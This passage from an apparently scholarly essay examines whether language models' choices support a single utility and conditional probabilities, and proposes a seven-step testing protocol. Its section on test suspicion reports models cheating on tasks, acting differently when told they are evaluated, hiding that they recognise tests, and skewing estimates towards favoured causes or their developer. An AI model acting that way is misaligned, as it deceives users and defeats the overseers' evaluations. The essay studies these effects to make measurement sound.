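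The tests of continuity and independence are weaker evidence of a model's own preferences than the other two, because their prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that fails has either not followed this instruction or made an arithmetic mistake. A model that switches back and forth as the chance of $30 rises violates the principle that a better chance of the better prize is never worse, but it does not violate the continuity axiom, which no finite set of answers can violate. The example that Tak and colleagues give for independence is also easy. The model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first option is at least as good however the lottery turns out. In Allais's problem, by contrast, the agent has to weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning.

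In a separate experiment, models chose between a sure sum and a gamble without being told to maximise money. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B almost always took the gamble when its expected payoff was higher than the sure sum and refused it when the expected payoff was lower. The utility fitted to its choices was nearly proportional to money. Without reasoning, differences in expected payoff often had little effect on models' choices. Buchanan and Foster had models choose investments without reasoning first, and found some risk aversion in every model. A utility fitted to one kind of financial choice may therefore fail to predict another.

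When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to pretend that it was afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had the higher expected payoff. A utility fitted to the model's choices under one prompt may therefore not describe its choices under another. This change in behavior does not violate risk invariance, since playing a frightened character is different from learning that some event has occurred.

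The researchers also had the models choose between two urns, each with 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won the prize. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people typically do. One Olmo model appeared neutral because its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

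Tak and colleagues interpret the preference for the known urn as ambiguity aversion, which would rule out a single probability. However, an expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice if it assigned red a less than even chance in the unknown urn. If it assigned the two colours equal chances, it would be indifferent, but because the prompt required a choice, it might always break the tie in favour of the known urn. The test would be decisive if the experimenter made black the winning colour in half of the trials and added a dollar to the prize for the unknown urn. A model that still chose the known urn for both colours would have to assign each colour a less than even chance in the unknown urn, which no single probability allows.

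### Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

Incoherent answers cost an agent money only if it acts on them. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), whose work Andrews describes, built Dutch books against models' stated probabilities, as well as *money pumps*, which are series of trades that take money from an agent whose preferences form a cycle. The prices in *Sparks of Rationality* suggest another example. For small items such as mugs and notebooks, the most Qwen3 4B would pay averaged $7.89, while the least it would accept to sell averaged $5.17. If it acted on both prices, it would lose an average of $2.72 each time it bought an item and sold it back. People usually make the opposite error and ask for more than they would pay, so they miss some trades but don't lose money in this way.

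*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is open to both kinds of exploitation. Even if the argument is right, it does not show how large the losses would be. A developer can also correct a model's answers before anyone acts on them, as Chadwick and colleagues did.

A Dutch book assumes that the agent would bet at the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, examined whether models' stated probabilities explain their decisions at all. They gave each model information about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They then applied two tests that do not require knowing the model's utility.

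The first test is whether the model's stated probability includes all the information about the disease that its decisions reflect. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the disease. If 40% of those it diagnoses turn out to have it, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. The second test is whether the model moves towards actions that are relatively better if the patient has the disease as its stated probability rises. A model passes both tests if and only if some approximately rational agent with those beliefs could behave as it does. The definition of such an agent is broad and allows random errors in its choices.

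The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first test. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The improvement was clearly greater than zero in only half of the 16 combinations. On the second test, decisions moved strictly in the right direction in nine combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on childhood fever, violated even that.

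A model can fail the first test even if it uses the same belief to answer and to decide. Suppose it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% when it answers, but diagnoses the disease only when the unrounded probability is above 30%. Its decision then shows whether that probability was above 30%, which its answer does not. Random variation in the stated probabilities would have a similar effect. The test also assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient has the disease, so a model that considered a false alarm worse for frail patients could fail even if it reported its beliefs exactly. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass.

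They also checked whether the probabilities were coherent with one another. This check used the same averaging condition as the last check on forecasts, with a further fact about the patient in place of Q. The AI models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one, so neither test can replace the other.

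Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the connection between beliefs and choices inside the models that recommend flights. They estimated each model's beliefs about the user with *linear probes*, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, and calculated which flight those beliefs would favour under expected utility. The model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations did about as well as its estimated beliefs allowed, while the model trained on users' choices did worse than its beliefs allowed, so it was not using all the information it had. Copying the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second's recommendations, but not to the first model's level.

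This is better evidence of a link than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the beliefs and saw the recommendations change. But the link was only partial. When a model's estimated beliefs in a particular case were closer to the Bayesian program's, its choice probabilities were not significantly closer. And since the models were predicting what a user wanted, the experiment provides little evidence about any values the models themselves may have.

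### What no study has yet tested

Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) comes closer to testing beliefs and utilities together. His model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among several options and replaces each option's utility with α times its expected utility, where α measures how closely choices follow expected utility. Helzner estimated α, the beliefs and the utilities from choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about insurance claims and bets on urns. He varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. On the insurance claims, GPT-4o's α clearly fell as the temperature rose. The result for Claude was inconclusive, because the experiment could only have detected a drop in α of roughly half or more.

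The method assumes a joint representation of beliefs and utilities with random errors and estimates the size of those errors, so it does not test whether such a representation exists. The choices also provided little information about the beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. The model fitted the data adequately, but it could assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims or bets, so this fit is weak evidence that the beliefs are real.

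The Echenique–Saito test would be more informative, because it determines exactly whether one belief and one concave utility can explain a set of purchases. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this or a similar test to a language model.

The evidence on conditional preferences has a larger gap. Paleka et al. and Yamin et al. tested conditional probabilities, and Qiu et al. tested learning, but none of them had a model rank the same lotteries given different events, so they did not test risk invariance. They also did not test dynamic consistency, because they did not compare a model's plan before some news with its choice afterwards. A model could pass all their tests and still have no single utility that holds on every supposition, like the grower who became bolder after the forecast of a cold night.

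## How to test conditional choices before fitting a utility

A fitting program returns numbers for any set of choices, so the checks for a joint representation have to come before the fit. The order in the table is a proposal based on the theorems and on experiments with prompts, since nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on an AI system. Each step relies on the ones above it. For example, there is no point in calculating probabilities from choices that depend on which option comes first.

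| Step | Result that should stop the inference |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the role, and vary order, labels and wording | The ranking changes with features that should not matter |
| 2. Decide whether the model supposes the event, hears it as a fact or finds evidence of it | The model doubts the event, or the three forms give different rankings and the experimenter has pooled them |
| 3. Test the ranking within each event | More cycles or dominated choices than random error would produce |
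| 4. Compare sure outcomes, and the trade-offs between them, across events | The model accepts different odds for the same outcomes given different events |
| 5. Infer conditional probabilities from bets | The probabilities violate the chain rule |
| 6. Infer the same probability from several pairs of acts | The pairs give different answers |
| 7. Predict held-out choices | A separate utility for each event predicts clearly better than a shared one |

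### Order, labels and wording

Andrews recommends giving the model the same role for every question in a batch. In a 2025 study by Wen, which Andrews cites, personas such as "biotechnology expert" made models' budget choices satisfy GARP substantially less often, so a result for one role may not hold for another.

The test has to keep the role fixed and vary everything that should not affect the choice. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities, using 50 paraphrases of the question of which they preferred. With numbers, the paraphrase explained more of the variation in results than the pair did for three of the five models. Most of the variation was noise. Few people would expect firm preferences between two random numbers, so choices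 with more at stake may well be steadier.

An experimenter who picks the wording that gives the most coherent answers may end up measuring how the model sorts the options instead of which it prefers. When the model was asked which of two numbers it would "put first", reversing only 0.2% of its choices would have produced a perfect ranking, compared with about a third when it was asked which it would "personally fancy". But "put first" sounds like a request to sort, and when the options were names or cities, the model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically.

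Rewording can also change a fitted utility without worsening the fit. Buchanan and Foster repeated their investment questions with two other wordings. Under both, Ministral 3 8B's fitted risk aversion fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while the share of variation that the utility explained stayed at about 90% or more. This drop is enough to reverse Ministral's ranking of the two investments in the earlier comparison with Qwen, putting the riskier one first. Gemma 4 31B's risk aversion hardly changed, so the problem varies a lot between models.

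The order of the options affects a model's choice most when the model is close to indifferent between them. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. Steps 4 to 6 look for the odds at which a model is indifferent, so the experimenter needs to ask every question equally often in both orders. Letting the model reason first doesn't reliably reduce the position bias. It increased the bias in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, even relative to the effect of a better return.

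The experimenter should also draw new labels for every trial, ask each question in a fresh conversation, and record refusals and neutral answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares models' answers to abstract questions with their choices in concrete settings, counts a neutral answer as support for neither option. That is reasonable for its purpose, but here a neutral answer may indicate either indifference or a gap in the ranking. If wordings that mean the same thing still give opposite rankings after the experimenter averages over both orders, there is no single ranking for a utility to represent.

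### Suspicion of a test

A model may also choose differently because it thinks someone is testing it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates were biased towards the side that funded the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 once revised its estimate several times, from 54 million spots to 36 million, which was below the threshold of 40 million. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as part of an evaluation reduced this bias in almost every model, and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting.

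Newer models may be more sensitive to such a sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line about benchmarking to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. A model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they guessed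 the purpose correctly, and in 23% of attempts where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

None of these studies measured a ranking of outcomes, so the size of the effect on fitted utilities is unknown. Conditional choices add another risk because some events sound more like a test than others. If a model treats "a reactor is about to melt down" as a safety test and "it is raining" as an ordinary remark, its trade-offs may differ between the two events even though its values are the same.

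An experimenter can check for this by adding a line about testing to half of the questions on each event. If the line changes the ranking, the utility may describe the model's choices only under test conditions. If it changes the ranking for just one event, step 4 cannot be trusted. The experimenter should not rely on the model to mention a test, because according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a better check, which is whether the model can tell the test material from records of real use.

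A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Inferring values from a model's choices requires this property, and a low rate of suspicion that it is being tested is only a substitute.

### Three ways to introduce an event

Suppose the model plays the manager of a clinic and the event is a transport strike. The experimenter can introduce the strike in three ways:

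- *As a supposition*: "Suppose there is a strike tomorrow. Which contract would you want to have?"
- *As a fact*: "There is a strike today. Which contract do you want?"
- *As evidence*: the model opens the clinic's email and finds a notice from the transport union.

The answers can differ without the model being incoherent. The model may doubt the notice, or learn other things from it, such as how long the strike will last. The experimenter should therefore ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely the strike now is. If the model answers 80%, its choice is not a choice given a strike. The grammar of a supposition also matters, because "if there were a strike" may call for different beliefs from "if there is a strike".

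Some existing prompts don't specify this. Ajayi and colleagues described their options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model could reasonably take this as a question about everything the observation is evidence for, not just the kayak.

The experimenter can use any of the three forms for the remaining steps, as long as it is the same one for every event. Comparing choices across two forms provides a further test. If the model chooses one contract in advance for the case of a strike, but chooses another when told that there is a strike, it has either violated dynamic consistency or learned more than the fact of the strike.

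### A constructed example

The figures in this example are invented. Tomorrow there will be a strike, a storm or a normal day. "Disruption" means a strike or a storm. A clinic will receive 1,000, 600, 200 or no doses of a vaccine, depending on its contract and on which of the three happens.

*Step 3.* Given each event, the model prefers more doses to fewer, and its choices contain no cycles. Given a disruption, it ranks the contracts in this order:

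1. 1,000 doses either way
2. 600 doses either way
3. The air contract: 1,000 doses in a strike and none in a storm
4. The road contract: 600 doses in a strike and 200 in a storm
5. 200 doses either way
6. No doses either way

The experimenter also varies what the contracts would deliver on a normal day. This should not change the rankings given a disruption, and it does not. Every ranking within an event passes.

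*Step 4.* On every supposition, the model is indifferent between 600 doses and a 70% chance of 1,000 (with none otherwise), and between 200 doses and a 30% chance of 1,000 (with none otherwise). So 0, 200, 600 and 1,000 doses have utilities of 0, 30, 70 and 100 whatever the event. If the model had instead required a 70% chance given a strike and an 85% chance given a storm to be indifferent to 600 doses, the experimenter would have had to stop, or to ask whether "600 doses" left out too much. A storm might injure people and so change what 600 doses can achieve. As with Allais's choices, the experimenter should settle such descriptions before collecting the data.

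*Step 5.* Each bet pays 1,000 doses if an event occurs and none otherwise. The model values a bet on a disruption the same as a 50% chance of 1,000 doses, and a bet on a strike the same as a 30% chance. Given a disruption, the bet on a strike is identical to the air contract, and the model values it the same as a 60% chance. The chain rule requires the probability of a strike to be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the 30% above, so the bets pass.

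They might not have passed if the model's probabilities depended on what was at stake. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. It therefore helps to offer each bet in reverse as well, here with 1,000 doses in a storm and none in a strike. The two implied probabilities should add up to 1. A higher total suggests that the model considers an event more likely when something good depends on it, while a lower total suggests aversion to ambiguity.

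*Step 6.* Using the averaging formula, we can calculate the probability of a strike given a disruption from the value of any contract that delivers different amounts in a strike and a storm. The model values the road contract at 44.

| Contract | Utility in a strike | Utility in a storm | Value given a disruption | Implied probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 100 | 0 | 60 | (60 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.60 |
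| Road | 70 | 30 | 44 | (44 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.35 |

No single probability fits both rows. At 0.60, the road contract should be worth 54. That would still put it fourth, so the ranking in step 3 looked fine. The bets in step 5 didn't reveal the problem because they used only the best and worst outcomes.

Two common explanations do not account for the difference between the implied figures. If doses were worth twice as much in a strike, the figures would not be true probabilities, but they would still be equal. A worst-case agent would use its lowest probability of a strike for both contracts, since both deliver more in a strike, so its figures would also be equal. The model may assign a higher probability to a strike when 1,000 doses depend on it, or it may value mixed contracts by some rule other than averaging. Testing more pairs of contracts, including reversed ones, would help distinguish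 these explanations.

### Whether sampling error explains the gap

Before drawing any conclusion, the experimenter has to ask how precisely the choices determine 0.60 and 0.35. If a contract is worth v, and its outcomes in a strike and a storm are worth a and b, the implied probability is p = (v − b)/(a − b). When the errors in the three values are independent and fairly small, the standard error of p is approximately

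√[s_v² + p² s_a² + (1 − p)² s_b²] / |a − b|,

where each s is the standard error of one value. This is the *delta method*, which Buchanan and Foster use for their measure of risk aversion, also a ratio. It becomes unreliable when a and b are close together.

Suppose the experimenter used 20 wordings, and the estimates of each value had a standard deviation of 9 points across wordings. Each average then has a standard error of 9/√20, or about 2 points. For the air contract, a and b are 100 and 0 by definition, so the standard error of p is about 0.02. For the road contract it is about 0.06, mainly because the error is divided by 40 instead of 100. The gap of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38, so sampling error is a poor explanation for it.

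With three wordings, each value would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.58. Even that interval is too narrow, because three wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wordings vary. The experimenter could not say whether the model passes or fails. Asking each of the three questions a thousand times would not help, because repetition reduces the noise within a wording but not the differences between wordings. Blumer and colleagues similarly count each pair of items once when testing their models' preferences, although each pair represents up to 100 comparisons.

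The calculation assumes independent errors, but a wording that raises one value may well raise another. A safer method is to calculate the gap separately for each wording and see how much the 20 gaps vary. Ten contracts also give 45 pairs of implied probabilities, and about two would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance even if the model were perfectly coherent, so it is better to fit one probability to all ten contracts and test the total misfit.

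The test also needs a standard for passing. The experimenter might decide beforehand that a gap smaller than 0.05 in either direction is harmless, and accept the model only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If a model passed whenever the test found no significant gap, the easiest way to pass would be to collect very little data. The odds in step 4 need the same kind of standard.

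### Predicting held-out choices

In step 7, the experimenter fits the choices twice, once with a shared utility and once with a separate utility for each event, and compares how well each version predicts held-out choices. With four outcomes, two of which define the zero and the unit, a shared utility has two free numbers, and separate utilities for a strike, a storm and a normal day have six. The separate version always fits the choices used to estimate it at least as well, so only held-out choices can show whether the extra numbers improve prediction.

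When the experimenter holds out a question, every ordering and wording of it should be held out too, as Chawla and colleagues do with their pairs. Otherwise, the fit could learn the answer from another version of the same question. Both fits also need to allow more random error on some events than on others, or a model that only chose less consistently during a storm would appear to have different values in a storm.

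In the constructed example, the separate utilities would do no better than the shared one, because the model's trade-offs are the same given every event. An experimenter who ran only step 7 would conclude that one utility is enough. The held-out questions therefore also need to include mixed contracts. Using a probability of 0.60, the shared utility assigns the road contract a value of 54 and predicts that the model will prefer it to a 50% chance of 1,000 doses. The model values the contract at 44, so it chooses the lottery.

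### What to report

A report should give a single utility only if all seven steps succeed. It should include with the utility the conditional probabilities, the role, the wordings and how the prompts introduced each event.

If the rankings within each event pass the coherence tests but the trade-offs differ between events, the experimenter can report a separate utility for each event. Each may predict choices well for its own event, but it would be a mistake to average them or to say that the model cares more about doses in a strike than in a storm.

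A range is appropriate when the answers are consistent but too few to single out one utility. If the model prefers 600 doses to a 65% chance of 1,000, but prefers a 75% chance of 1,000 to the 600 doses, the utility of 600 doses lies between 65 and 75. Andrews suggests that once a model has passed the tests of rationality, we study the whole set of probabilities and utilities that fit its observed choices. A range is misleading when the answers contradict each other. Reporting "0.35 to 0.60" for the chance of a strike would suggest that the right number lies in that range, when no number in it fits both contracts.

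If the choices fail in the first three steps, the experimenter should report no utility, only the choices and how they failed. The clinic model falls between these cases. Its utilities of 0, 30, 70 and 100 describe how it trades off known amounts of vaccine at known odds, whatever the event. But no conditional probability accompanies them, so the experimenter should report that the model has no joint representation and that the utilities do not predict its choices between mixed contracts.

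## What a fitted utility shows about an AI system's values

Suppose a model passes all seven steps, so that one utility and one conditional probability reproduce every choice the experimenter collected. Those choices are all answers to questions about which option the model prefers. Calling the utility the model's values implies that it also guides what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

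### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this in June 2026 with the seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Three of its four kinds of outcome concerned saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given country, and animals of a given species. The fourth concerned political policies.

The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which text was better, without seeing the incentives. The researchers used the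 same method to compare other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

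The first row is based on 8,400 pairs of texts, and the high-utility outcome had no clear advantage for any combination of model and task. A wider gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The exhortation did improve the models' work, so they were capable of writing better. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the size of the exhortation's.

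The exhortation is an imperfect comparison, though. It made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. It may have worked as a request for more elaborate writing, and if so, it doesn't show that the models had been holding back effort. The harmful outcomes are closer to a test of motivation, because the models wrote worse when only the consequence of winning had changed. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so the poor writing may be a mild form of refusal.

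A model that doubts the sponsor exists also has no reason to try harder. A reader commenting on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, pointed out how hard it is to make an essay task with human lives at stake seem realistic. The reply was that a more explicit prompt would show the models what the experimenter wanted to see.

Preferences seem to predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the final round of several games. Because there were no later moves to plan for,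 poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

The June study concludes that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This conclusion is fair if the concern is that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. But a model that ranks some nationalities above others could still give biased advice about where to send aid, even if the ranking doesn't motivate it.

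### Being representable and having beliefs and desires

These experiments bear on an older philosophical dispute. A representation theorem shows only that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected-utility maximiser, not that the agent has that maximiser's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare treating the agent as that maximiser to describing a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires, which fits what the machine does even though it is not a person.

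They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, takes a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Something similar could happen if a developer trained a model to give certain answers to pairwise comparisons and changed nothing else about it.

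Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for anyone who claims that preferences and desires can't differ in this way. If the link between them is an empirical claim, the evidence about people is against it, since people reliably violate the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. If the link is true by definition, "utility" no longer means what we ordinarily mean by desire. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always find a utility that makes these choices consistent, perhaps by including a special pleasure in bargains. But a utility that accounts for every habit and bias is only what remains of the agent's preferences after subtracting its beliefs.

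Researchers have to test AI systems separately, as the June study did, because these systems might satisfy the axioms better or worse than people do.

### Other descriptions of the same choices

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences need not have probabilities as its degrees of belief. Suppose the fruit grower from the first section, who gives frost a probability of 0.3, instead has a degree of belief of 9p + 1 wherever we had assigned a probability p. The grower's degree of belief is then 3.7 in frost, 7.3 in no frost and 10 in a certainty. These are not probabilities, since 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11 rather than 10. Suppose the grower also evaluates acts by a different rule, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by the degree of belief in it, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. Waiting is worth (3.7 × 0 − 0)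 + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63, and picking is worth 10 × 6 − 6 = 54. These are nine times the usual expected utilities of 7 and 6, and the same is true of every other act, so no choice could distinguish the two descriptions.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that Zynda's two descriptions represent the same state of mind in different notation. Similarly, one can record lengths on a scale where joining two rods means multiplying their numbers instead of adding them, without changing the rods. Changing the numbers that describe an agent doesn't change the agent either, as long as the rule for using them changes to match.

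Other alternatives describe a different psychology. Suppose the grower's degree of belief is the square of the original probability, so it is 0.49 for no frost. The grower is also optimistic about risk, and weights the better result by the square root of that degree of belief. The weight on a full crop is then √0.49 = 0.7, so waiting is again worth 7. This grower is less confident and more daring than the original, but makes all the same choices. The state-dependent utilities discussed earlier are another such case. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that includes a more extreme case, an agent that tries to satisfy its preferences as little as possible. If the grower's true utilities were 0 for a full crop and 10 for none, and the grower always chose the worst option by that measure, the grower's choices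 would look ordinary to an observer.

Zynda responded that only the features shared by all such descriptions are real. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves only the order in which an agent ranks possibilities by likelihood. They object that we also need to be able to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, for instance to explain why one bet takes no thought and another a good deal. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that addition isn't meaningless for lengths just because another scale uses multiplication. The same goes for beliefs, so Zynda's example doesn't show that only their order is real.

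### The case for attributing beliefs anyway

The best reply to these doubts is that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways they make sense of. Its example is a language-model agent in a simulated town, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent had many separate conversations during the day, and without the goal, little would connect them or explain why a party gradually took shape.

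This standard is hard to meet if the observer has to predict a new kind of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied it to nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average result. For each case they asked three questions about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

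For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the method to two areas and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. The weaker models' answers followed the inferred belief less closely and changed more with the wording. For example, describing a decision as a bet often made these models more reluctant to act, even when the payoffs were equivalent.

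This is good evidence that belief is a useful concept for predicting what capable models do. It is much weaker evidence about desires, because the researchers specified a threshold or payoffs for 12 of the 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also found that a model's belief depends partly on the line of reasoning it follows. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, this accounted for about half of the variation in their stated probabilities. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence in two conversations.

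By the same standard, the utilities in the June study are real to a limited extent. They predict new choices between outcomes very well but hardly predict the quality of written work. An observer could reasonably call them the model's preferences when it answers such questions, but has no basis for treating them as goals.

### Whether capable agents must become coherent

Some writers on AI safety expect this gap to close. They argue that an incoherent agent can lose things it values and get nothing in return. They expect a sufficiently advanced system to avoid this, and therefore to maximise the expected value of some utility function.

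The standard illustration is the money pump, which Chadwick and colleagues used against real models. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, and trades C for B. It then pays a small sum to trade B for A, so it ends up with A again but has less money.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT) argues that no theorem shows that agents must act as expected-utility maximisers to avoid needless losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show that agents that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that other agents incur losses. Dutch-book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. According to the *complete class theorem*, any policy that does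 not maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities is worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the weakest assumption. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. Like the firm choosing between batteries and fuel cells, the agent has a gap in its ranking, so no utility represents its preferences. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar, and someone offers it the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference against either trade, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the egg and one dollar less.

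But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar won't take the egg alone, so it keeps the album. If the agent foresees the trades and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it act against a preference. If the rule forbade an option for being worse than X, which the agent had turned down, and the only alternative were even worse, then every option at this stage would be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

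The rule makes choices depend on the past. An agent that gave up the egg and the dollar for the album will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone, while one that has always owned the album may accept that trade. Thornley's agent therefore resembles the resolute agent with Ellsberg's urn, whose choice was affected by a payoff that could no longer occur. Gustafsson argues that escaping money pumps by being resolute runs into problems once someone spells out how it would work, and that some money pumps for cyclic preferences succeed even against agents that look ahead. Thornley points out that Gustafsson defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, which is different from predicting that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

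Each refusal limits what the agent will accept later, so the rule may fill the gaps in its preferences over time. But which gaps it fills, and how, depends on the order of the offers. Two copies of the agent could therefore end up with different rankings, and no utility fitted beforehand would have predicted both.

Thornley's argument about the theorems seems right. It means that capable systems aren't guaranteed to be coherent, but it gives no reason to expect gaps in their preferences. Training could still produce complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a choice for developers, who could build systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit a single utility overall. Tests like those in the previous section are therefore needed to find out whether a given system has such a utility.

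### Redescribing the outcomes

Any test of coherence can be made so easy that no agent can fail it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if an observer describes each outcome together with the alternative the agent gave up. "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are then different outcomes. The agent prefers "A instead of B" to "B instead of A", "B instead of C" to "C instead of B", and "C instead of A" to "A instead of C". Each of these six outcomes appears in only one comparison, so a utility of 1 for the three chosen outcomes and 0 for the others fits perfectly.

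The same trick works for any set of choices. In Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes, each outcome belongs to 499 pairs, and a utility has to fit them all at once. If each outcome's description includes the alternative it was offered against, there are 249,500 outcomes and each belongs to a single pair. Any pattern of answers is then coherent, even a random one, and the utility predicts nothing about pairs the observer hasn't asked about. Conditional preferences allow a similar move. If "600 doses during a strike" and "600 doses during a storm" count as different outcomes, a model can trade doses off differently in the two events without violating risk invariance.

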